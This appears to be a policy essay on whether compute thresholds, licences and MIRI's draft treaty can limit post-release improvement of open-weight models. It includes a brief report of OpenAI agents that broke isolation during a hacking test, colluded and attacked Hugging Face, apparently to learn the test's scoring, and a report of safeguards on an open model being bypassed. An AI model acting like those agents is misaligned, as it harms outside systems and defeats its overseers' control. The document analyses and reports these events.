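Groups in different places can also train a single model together. In ordinary training, the chips exchange their corrections after every adjustment, which requires very fast cables. For a model with 72 billion weights, one full exchange is about 144 gigabytes and takes 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At that rate, communication alone would take 16 years for the 450,000 adjustments the K2 Team made. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for a while and then share a compressed summary of the changes, so the sites spend much less time waiting.

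The American start-up Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-1, which it released in late 2024. It trained the 10-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. By the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

In May 2025 the company released INTELLECT-2, which is more relevant to the concern about open weights. It started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and contributors around the world helped improve it through reinforcement learning. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at problems, which machines can do separately.

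Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, is larger, with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers described it as the biggest pre-training run of its kind, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. Its size and token count imply roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, less than a quarter of the estimate for the largest K2-Horizon model.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the computing of the largest conventional runs. It found that the computing used in decentralised runs was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five years. That seems unlikely, because they grew from a very small base and need people willing to lend expensive chips.

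Under a halt, conventional training runs would stop growing, so it would be more useful to compare distributed runs with the legal limit. Training Covenant-72B already took about half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training.

Decentralised projects are not necessarily hard to regulate, however. Someone has to write the software, choose the data and combine the results, and the organisers of these runs have announced them publicly. A government could require the organisers to hold a licence even if it could not identify every contributor, but people who improve one another's published models have no organiser to license.

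### What a licence attaches to

In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues that most proposals for controlling AI rest on assumptions he calls "Big Compute". Under these assumptions, powerful models need enormous amounts of computing power, so only a few companies can build them, regulators can judge a model's likely capability before training begins, and inspectors can count the physical chips. Kembery expects these assumptions to weaken as models become smaller and easier to modify, but acknowledges that progress with small models may reach a ceiling.

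A licensing regime based on a computing threshold can control a large training run. Someone who later modifies the released model may use thousands of times less computing, and a threshold low enough to cover that work would also cover a great deal of harmless work.

The regime can also place duties on a known developer. Companies such as Moonshot and Mistral have offices, employees and money, so a government can fine them or demand documents. These measures work less well against people who publish modified models under pseudonyms, who far outnumber frontier companies.

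If the licence covers release, governments can stop a developer from publishing a model. They could in principle require permission for every modified version too, and hosting sites could refuse unlicensed ones. These measures would affect people who publish modified models on large sites, but not a company that downloaded a model and improved it for its own use. Such a company may be the greater problem during a halt.

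### The European test for people who modify a model

The European Union's AI Act does not require a licence to train a model, but the "provider" of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

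The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for the most capable models and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose ones. A modifier who becomes a provider is responsible only for the modification.

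If Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as K2, the run took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the threshold of a third is 3.1 × 10²⁴. A company could therefore spend roughly $5 million on computing to improve K3 before it acquired a provider's duties. That is well over ten times what DeepSeek spent on reinforcement learning for R1.

The test makes sense for the Act's purpose, because it would be unreasonable to ask every business that adapts a chatbot to produce the paperwork of a frontier laboratory. But it counts only the computing each modifier uses, so several companies could each add a fifth of the original computing, one after another, and apparently none of them would become a provider. A halt that relied on this test would leave later improvement almost unregulated.

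### The American rule that left out published weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the first American export control on model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. The rule did not cover open-weight models of any size.

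The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that people who steal weights can copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly. It also considered weights especially valuable, because outsiders can often find or reconstruct a model's code and design more easily than they can train a new set of weights. Both points apply to published weights, but the bureau exempted them. The exemption followed its usual practice and was meant to confine the controls to "the starkest risks" and leave most AI technology alone. The bureau judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time.

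The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign government would have no reason to steal it. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from the licence requirement. The rule exempted models made by further training of published weights too, unless the extra training was very large.

The same framework shows how differently export officials and halt advocates think about chips. Each year, it allowed exporters to ship a limited quantity of chips without a licence to most individual buyers outside China and other restricted countries. That quantity is about 1,700 H100s by the conversion in MIRI's draft treaty. Running at full speed, these could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a week, the amount MIRI wants to ban.

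Companies were due to start complying with the framework on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it. The first American attempt to license weights ended before it had any practical effect, and even if enforced, it would not have applied to people who later modified the weights.

### How MIRI's draft treats later training

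The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and set lower limits for work on existing models. Any single post-training run above 10²³ FLOP would be illegal, and one between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP would need approval.

People could go on using released models, but Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to prevent large modifications. They answer the third premise by pointing out that large modifications need many chips for a long time, wherever the weights came from.

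The treaty would place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its use. Its definition of a cluster covers chips in one building, chips joined by fast connections, and chips "networked to perform workloads together". The decentralised training run for INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 H100s in different countries. Under the last part of the definition, they would probably have counted as one cluster even though no single site was large.

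The treaty's research restrictions, which cover decentralised training among other things, would require countries to stop people from publishing, funding or teaching banned work. Approved runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on a list kept by the treaty's technical body, so a developer could not get such a run approved to test a new algorithm.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a parallel treaty text, *Article IV*. It has the same numerical limits but does not require on-site inspectors to agree to each run. A run could go ahead if the international agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend the deadline.

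MIRI describes the thresholds as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train superintelligence with the methods and data that exist before the treaty, and that any later illegal research would not make 10²² enough. Its main aim is to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, so the draft can tolerate some progress in public models, provided that the danger level is far enough away.

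### What 16 chips can do

The limit on unmonitored clusters works together with the limits on training. At the precision the draft uses for counting, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The time a run takes is

days = FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶ × 86,400)

which gives about seven days for 10²² FLOP, 73 for 10²³ and 730 for 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues get the same result by assuming that the chips work at a lower precision, where they are twice as fast, and reach half their peak speed. They call this optimistic. If the chips reached only a third of the speed in the formula, as in the earlier cost estimates, everything would take three times as long.

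| Work | FLOP | 16 H100s at full speed | At a third of that speed | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 32 billion active weights | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | No approval needed |
| Reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, same model | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 18 hours | 2 days | No approval needed |
| Approval threshold | 10²² | 7 days | 22 days | Approval needed above this |
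| The K2 Team's fine-tuning of its largest model | 4.7 × 10²² | 34 days | 102 days | Approval needed |
| Post-training ceiling | 10²³ | 73 days | 7 months | Banned above this |
| Ceiling for new models | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 6 years | Banned above this |

The table shows that the draft would cover the kind of post-training that leading developers do. R1's reinforcement-learning stage would be near the ceiling. At two dollars per chip-hour, the $294,000 DeepSeek spent on it would pay for 147,000 chip-hours. That is between 2.6 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, depending on whether the chips reached 5% or a third of their peak. DeepSeek would have needed approval in either case and might have broken the ban.

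Smaller projects would not need approval. Locus's work on the enlarged version of PostTrainBench used about half the computing that would require it. A group could fine-tune K3 on 16 billion tokens before reaching the threshold. That is about three million worked examples of 5,000 tokens each, compared with the thousand used for s1.

For the largest models, memory may be a tighter limit than computing power. Sixteen H100s hold about 1.3 terabytes, which is less than even the compressed weights of K3.1 Pro. The draft measures clusters by speed, so an unmonitored cluster of equally fast chips with more memory could hold the compressed weights. People could then train a small set of added weights and leave the rest fixed, but full fine-tuning would need a larger cluster, which inspectors would be monitoring. Models a tenth the size of K3.1 Pro would fit on the unmonitored chips.

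The chip limit also has to be enforceable. MIRI thinks a two-year run on 16 chips would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected, but admits that clusters of this size probably cannot be monitored reliably. Scher and colleagues would consider lowering the limit to eight H100s, which would double the times in the table but make the rule harder to enforce. They expect large data centres to be easy to find and regard undeclared clusters as one of the main challenges.

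Controls on people have a similar limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, a figure based partly on Hugging Face's 8 million users in April 2025. Interviews and embedded auditors could cover much of the first group, but people in the second group have the skills to fine-tune a public model.

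### Successive runs by different groups

The draft treaty applies its limits to each training run, and none of its fifteen articles provides for adding together the runs that different groups perform on the same model. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this case, so the analysis that follows is an inference from the treaty's wording.

Suppose a university spends 9 × 10²¹ FLOP fine-tuning a public model and publishes the result, and eleven other groups in turn do the same amount of work on the latest version. The model has then had about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP of post-training, which exceeds the treaty's ceiling, but nobody has needed approval. A company that did the same training in one run would have broken the treaty.

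How serious this is depends partly on speed. If each group had only 16 unmonitored H100s, twelve rounds would take at least 79 days and probably closer to eight months, the same as if one group did all the work. The cap on unmonitored chips would therefore still slow the chain, even though the ceiling on post-training would not apply to it. Many groups working at once could do more training in total, but their versions would drift apart, and they would have to accept some losses when merging them.

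The draft would probably cover a group that deliberately divided a large training run into pieces, because it restricts training methods designed to evade the thresholds and Article I requires countries to prevent activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. An inspector could reasonably treat the pieces as one run. Unconnected groups that happened to build on one another's work would be different, because nobody would have planned the combined training or be responsible for it.

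The treaty's technical body could download the published versions like anyone else and test them. If they were improving quickly, its director could immediately lower the thresholds for thirty days. Keeping the change any longer would require the agreement of the United States and China. But a lower threshold would apply only to later runs, and the versions already published would stay in circulation.

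A better rule would count all the post-training a model had received since the treaty began:

FLOP allowed in the next run = 10²³ − post-training already done on that version and its ancestors

This would close the gap for groups that keep honest records, but it would also create new problems. Modifiers would have to report runs far smaller than 10²², and regulators would need a rule for merged models, which descend from more than one model. Someone could also publish a version without naming its source, and it might be hard to establish how much training it had received.

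Distillation also raises the question of which computing counts. Suppose a group trains a model with 32 billion active weights on 10 billion tokens of worked answers written by a public model with 104 billion active weights. Writing the answers takes about 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP and training on them about 1.9 × 10²¹. The draft counts the training, but writing the answers looks like ordinary inference, so about half of the computing might not count. A treaty could include it, but inspectors would then have to know what people intended to do with a model's outputs.

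### How much of the premise survives

A regime based on computing could reach some of the people who improve open-weight models, so the broadest version of the premise, that it can reach none of them, is wrong. A ceiling on post-training combined with monitored chips could stop outsiders from repeating what DeepSeek did with R1, or from continuing a public model's pre-training at large scale, even though nobody could recall the weights.

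The premise does hold for the European and American rules and for simple caps on new models. Advocates who propose a halt without a separate limit on post-training have no answer to it.

A narrower version of the argument still holds against MIRI's draft treaty. The draft would not cover training runs below 10²² FLOP, even long chains of them by unconnected groups, and it would not cover merging or most scaffolding. It would also come too late for any post-training done before it took effect. These gaps are a good reason to set the post-training ceiling early, and they give a release limit some value even alongside a strict treaty. How much value depends on whether these improvements can bring a public model close to the danger level before they run out.

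## The reply that gains after release are modest

Some people accept that nobody can recall published weights but doubt that this threatens a halt. They expect the gains from fine-tuning and scaffolding to run out well before a released model becomes dangerous.

Scott Alexander gives a short version of this reply in a footnote to an Astral Codex Ten essay, where he says that people who hold open weights cannot improve upon them. He explains there why he no longer worries about open release as he did in 2016, when he and several others objected to OpenAI's plan to be open. They expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could simply leak, in which case anyone with an open model would have been able to become a frontier laboratory. He writes that nobody had yet understood how much computing and training would matter.

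### Why a released model might stay near its starting level

The reply relies partly on the idea that pre-training limits what a model can learn to do later. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tests a version of this by pre-training small puzzle-solving models of ten sizes, using between 6.5 × 10¹⁶ and 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and then fine-tuning them on the same number of puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with more pre-training consistently scored higher after fine-tuning.

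This only partly supports the reply, because every model could improve a great deal while their ranking stayed the same. The largest run also used about a fifteen-thousandth of the computation that MIRI's cap allows, and much larger models may behave differently.

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos give a more intuitive reason to expect a limit. They think it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as good at competitive programming as GPT-4 without training a new model. But GPT-4's training took roughly 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2's, so the example rules out only enormous gains.

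Outsiders also have less computing power than the companies that train these models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) estimated that if developers kept increasing the computation for reasoning training tenfold every few months, it would match the amount used in the largest training runs within about a year. Growth would then slow to about fourfold a year. If the best post-training needs that much computation, a university can get only a small part of the benefit. Moonshot's improvement of Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro is consistent with this, since Moonshot had also trained the original model.

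The rest of the reply is that open models improve mainly because companies keep releasing new ones. *Open Weight Durability* (2026), a blog post, argues that these releases are not inevitable. Large models are extremely expensive to train, and the post claims that none of the companies now publishing them is recovering the cost. It attributes the releases to overinvestment in AI, OpenAI and Anthropic's lead, the prestige of open models and lax regulation. On this view, a halt that stopped new releases would also stop most of the progress in open models.

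### Measuring a gain in training computation

Whether a gain is modest depends on the unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced compute-equivalent gain so that they could compare improvements on different tests. They start with the score of a model trained with C FLOP, add an enhancement and measure the score again. They then estimate C′, the computation that would have produced the higher score without the enhancement. This gives

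compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

For example, Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion weights on the same amount of text. Prompting the smaller one to reason step by step raised its score on two mathematics tests by more than moving to the larger one did. Training the larger model took about nine times as much computation, so the prompting was equivalent to about a ninefold increase.

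Often no larger model has the same score as the improved one, so the gain has to be estimated. In one case, a model trained with 200 times the computation scored 20 points higher than the original, while a better way of checking answers added 8 points. Davidson and colleagues assumed that each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, and estimated that the better checking was equivalent to training with 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the computation.

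They ran no experiments of their own. Instead they analysed fourteen published enhancements in five groups, covering tools, prompting, scaffolding, methods of choosing among many answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than twentyfold. These are some of their estimates:

| Enhancement | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost of running the model |
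|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
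| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

The one-time compute was usually less than 1% of what pre-training used, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1% is 4 × 10²² FLOP, which would need approval under MIRI's draft. Work using 0.01% would fall far below the approval threshold, but the fine-tuning on scientific text would exceed the draft's limit on post-training.

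The largest gains are often the least informative. Gains are measured against the effect of extra pre-training, so even a small improvement looks enormous on a test where extra pre-training barely helps. The measure does not work at all for tasks that a model cannot attempt without scaffolding, such as acting on a website. Researchers also tend to publish results from the tests on which their methods do best. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning on newer models, and say the larger PaLM model inflated the original estimate because it had too little training for its size.

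Developers now apply many of these methods before release, as they do the recipe from *s1*. The gains relevant to a halt are therefore those from methods that come after release or that the developer did not use.

### Estimates for newer methods

Reasoning training shows how large such a gain can be. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the model it probably came from. Epoch fitted a curve relating pre-training computation to test scores and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training to match o1 on a set of very hard science questions. Across several pairs of models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times as much, with a central value of about 10.

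Epoch thinks the reasoning training added less than 20% to the training computation, but the models also write much more text before answering. Using results for Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to the extra text. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributes a gain of roughly threefold. About a tenth of the tests Epoch checked showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were largest in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

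People can also make up for less computation in training by using more at run time. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a model that matched another trained with ten times the computation by writing 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. MIRI notes that beyond some point, more computation at run time stops helping.

Better post-training can improve a model without making its answers longer. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes how the developers of OLMoE, an open model, raised its average score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pre-training unchanged. The newsletter compares this to Formula 1, where teams can gain more from adjusting a car over a season than from the next new chassis. This counts against the reply, because even if pre-training limits what a model can do, there may still be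 plenty of room to improve it afterward. However, OLMoE's developers were improving their own model and had full access to its data and code.

Recent evidence also suggests that gains level off. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined AI agents that post-train other models. One kind of agent, which learned from experience, used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the basic version. This improved results on easier mathematics and programming, with most of the gain coming early. On the hardest mathematics test, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents mostly refined their original approach instead of finding a better one. Rising PostTrainBench scores suggest that new agents may do better, but running the same agent for longer does not seem to be enough.

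Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate how such gains add up over time. They combined enhancements published between 2020 and 2023 and got a rate of about tenfold a year, though other reasonable assumptions gave anything from fourfold to fortyfold. They warn readers not to take the number too seriously. Researchers had also been using more computing for enhancements each year and applying them to successive models, which would hide diminishing returns on any one model.

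### A worked estimate of the total gain

Suppose outsiders find two enhancements for a released model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about the figure that MIRI gives for DeepSeek-R1. One is worth fivefold and the other threefold. If the gains multiply, the model performs like one trained with

4 × 10²⁴ × 5 × 3 = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 60 times MIRI's cap on new models, although the model was already four times over the cap when its developer released it. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the fifteenfold gain is worth

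ln(15) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.5 years of progress

The enhancements may overlap, though. For example, both might help a model notice its mistakes. Lifland and colleagues allow for this by counting the largest gain in full and raising the next largest to the power 0.6, which gives 5 × 3^0.6, or about 9.7. They chose the exponent largely by judgement.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a set of pre-training improvements separately and then together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured combined gain was 7.9-fold. As a rough check, shrinking the fifteenfold gain in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale would leave about 6.2-fold.

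The gains could also level off or cover only some tasks. If the model reached its limit with the first enhancement, the second would add nothing. If both enhancements worked, but on only two of five equally important kinds of task, the geometric mean of the gains would be 15^(2/5), or about 3.

| Assumption | Total gain | Equivalent training run | Multiple of MIRI's cap | Years of progress at threefold a year |
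|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains multiply | 15 | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 60 | 2.5 |
| Gains overlap, with an exponent of 0.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 39 | 2.1 |
| Gains overlap as much as in the pre-training experiment | 6.2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 25 | 1.7 |
| The second enhancement adds nothing | 5 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 1.5 |
| Gains multiply, but on two of five kinds of task | 3.0 on average | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 12 | 1.0 |

The fifteenfold figure is therefore probably too high for these two enhancements, and a supporter of the reply can reasonably argue for a gain between threefold and tenfold. The last row can mislead, though. If the two kinds of task were programming and mathematics, the model would have gained the full fifteenfold on much of the work in AI research. An average across all tasks would hide that gain, which is the one that matters most to a halt.

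### How fast training methods improve

The conversion into years depends on how quickly the computation needed for a given capability falls, and estimates of this vary widely. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others, which covered only pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared the training computation of models with similar capabilities and found yearly falls of between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Its researchers had little data and called the method "quite unreliable".

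In December 2025 Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, used a similar method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each score level on Artificial Analysis's index, he tracked the least computation anyone had used to reach it between 2023 and 2025. The computation needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and 200-fold. As a check, he compared two Qwen models that Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The later one was more capable and had used about a tenth of the training computation.

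Commenters criticised how much the results depended on a few models. The training computation needed to reach one level of performance appeared to fall almost 30,000-fold a year, partly because the first model to reach it, Grok 3, had used far more computation than a Claude model that came out a week later. Scher replied that the median barely changed without the outliers, but accepted that newer models may have had more training aimed at the tests, and that many of them use more computing at run time, which his figures leave out.

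The table applies the different rates to the worked example. The last column gives the time before a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the most MIRI's cap allows, would match the released model with its full fifteenfold gain.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis | Years of progress in a 15-fold gain | Years until a new model at the cap catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.9 | 5.9 |
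| 3-fold | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 6-fold | High end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 20-fold | Scher's overall estimate | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Faster progress in methods makes the gain on the released model look smaller. If methods improved 20-fold a year during a halt, legal new models would overtake the enhanced one in less than a year and a half, and the cap would be a more urgent problem than open weights.

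But a halt would probably slow this progress even without a ban on research. Scher's estimate measures how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less computation, and he points out that they can use the outputs of stronger models to do so. Under a halt, no stronger models would appear. Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains in pre-training depend heavily on scale. Others had estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but in small training runs Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over an older design grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the researchers raised the standard the models had to reach.

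Their own experiments used models with fewer than 30 million weights and did not cover post-training, so the results do not show that enhancements to released models would slow down too. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from enhancements. While the cap kept new models small, someone who had downloaded a very large model could use methods that work only at that scale. If so, a halt would weaken one source of progress and give people with open weights a relative advantage.

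### When a modest gain is enough

A gain matters if it is larger than the gap between the released model and the danger level. With a tenfold gap, the model in the worked example would cross the danger level if the gains multiplied but fall just short if they overlapped. With a thousandfold gap, it would stay well below that level under every assumption in the table. Someone who thinks gains are modest therefore also needs a reason to think the gap is large.

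Nobody has a reliable estimate of that gap. When MIRI explained its cap, it believed that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close to some dangerous capabilities. It singled out the ability to do AI research, because widespread access to that ability would make a ban on such research harder to verify. The gap also shrinks with each stronger open release, so the reply may be less convincing about Kimi K3.1 Pro than it was about Llama 3.

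Scher goes further and argues that nobody can put an upper limit on what today's models could do. He imagines someone claiming that the best current models could automate 95% of AI research tasks, given four years of work by a strong team and a tenth of the computation used for their pre-training. He expects most people worried about AI to consider this false, but sees no way to disprove it. Researchers move to a new model within about a year and change the tasks they care about every couple of years, so they never find out what the old model could have done. He thinks the last model people fully explored was BERT, a 2018 language model that thousands of researchers studied for years.

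This weakens the evidence that open models improve mainly through new releases, because a halt would give people a reason to keep working on old ones. Scher also cites an interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company's models from GPT-4o in April 2024 until December 2025 used the same pre-training. If so, OpenAI kept improving one base model for more than a year and a half, though with vast computing power and its own staff, which outsiders would not have.

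Scher's argument does not show that the gains would be large. His claim that current models could plausibly automate almost all of today's AI research is a personal judgement, and it may be wrong even if nobody can disprove it. The argument does shift some of the burden of proof, because released weights stay public even if the optimistic estimate of modest gains proves wrong. Davidson and colleagues suggest handling this kind of uncertainty by applying restrictions at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous.

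The reply is strongest if research into better post-training stops along with large training runs. Outsiders would then have only known methods, many of which the developer would have used before release. A ban on such research would help, but this work would be much harder to detect than a large pre-training run.

The length of the halt matters even more. Suppose enhancements yield a tenfold gain in the first year, as in the central estimate by Lifland and colleagues. If the rate stayed constant, the total gain would reach 100-fold after two years and 100,000-fold after five. If each year's gain were instead half the previous year's on a logarithmic scale, the total would be about 32-fold after two years and 87-fold after five, and would never reach 100-fold. The two assumptions differ by a factor of about three over two years and more than a thousand over five, so someone planning a halt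 of decades needs to know which is more accurate.

Lifland and colleagues propose experiments that would help answer this. Researchers would keep one model fixed, apply many enhancements separately and in combination, and measure the effect on tasks relevant to dangerous capabilities. Repeating the tests on the same model as new methods appeared would show whether its gains were running out.

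## The reply that closed frontier labs drive the risk

Others accept that outsiders may improve open-weight models but reply that the main danger comes from frontier companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models closed. These companies reach each new capability first, so everyone else has time to prepare before open models catch up. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were OpenAI's. Limits on open weights would also leave the most powerful AI in the hands of these few companies. On this view, people who fear loss of control should push to regulate the closed labs and leave open models alone.

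### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure the closed labs' lead in time. They take an open-weight model's score on the day its weights come out and find the first closed model that had already matched it:

lag = date the open weights came out − date a public closed model first reached that score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far major open-weight releases since 2024 lagged the frontier, using an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December because 29 more days had passed. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

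Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points on its index, which combines many tests. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the closed models' lead looks larger in points than in months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it ran fewer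 tests of that kind. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

Later results do not show the gap closing steadily. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

| Who measured | Ability | Published | Lag |
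|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | about 3 months |

Mozilla, which advocates for open models, also put the lag at about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In its summary of GLM-5.2's hacking ability, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American ones, but did not give a lag.

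The true lead may be longer than these figures suggest. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. But people who run private tests may use hosting companies that run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

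### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

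The attack supports the reply, because the agents ran inside a closed company during a test and keeping every open model private would not have prevented it. It also weakens an argument that defenders of open models have used against regulating development. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Howard wrote that a model cannot cause harm without being used, so developing one cannot be harmful. But development at a modern lab includes running a model as an agent, sometimes with access to other people's systems.

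One incident is limited evidence of how often each kind of model causes trouble. Closed labs run very large numbers of agents and keep records of what they do, so METR could investigate. Nobody keeps such records for all the agents running on downloaded weights, so a similar attack by one of them might remain unexplained.

The aftermath also showed an advantage of closed models over open-weight models, which their developers cannot deactivate after release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in Washington that the company had permanently deactivated the model, according to notes that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in his newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* (2026).

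### What a few months of warning would be worth

Scott Alexander estimates in an Astral Codex Ten essay that closed labs have kept a lead of about six months for several years. He argues that if closed AIs were aligned and open models were dangerous, the closed AIs could use those months to warn people, prepare and plan. But he says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. If the closed models were misaligned, they would become dangerous first, and their lead would not protect anyone.

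Hacking offers a real example of how a lead can be used. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late September Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. In the paper's simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

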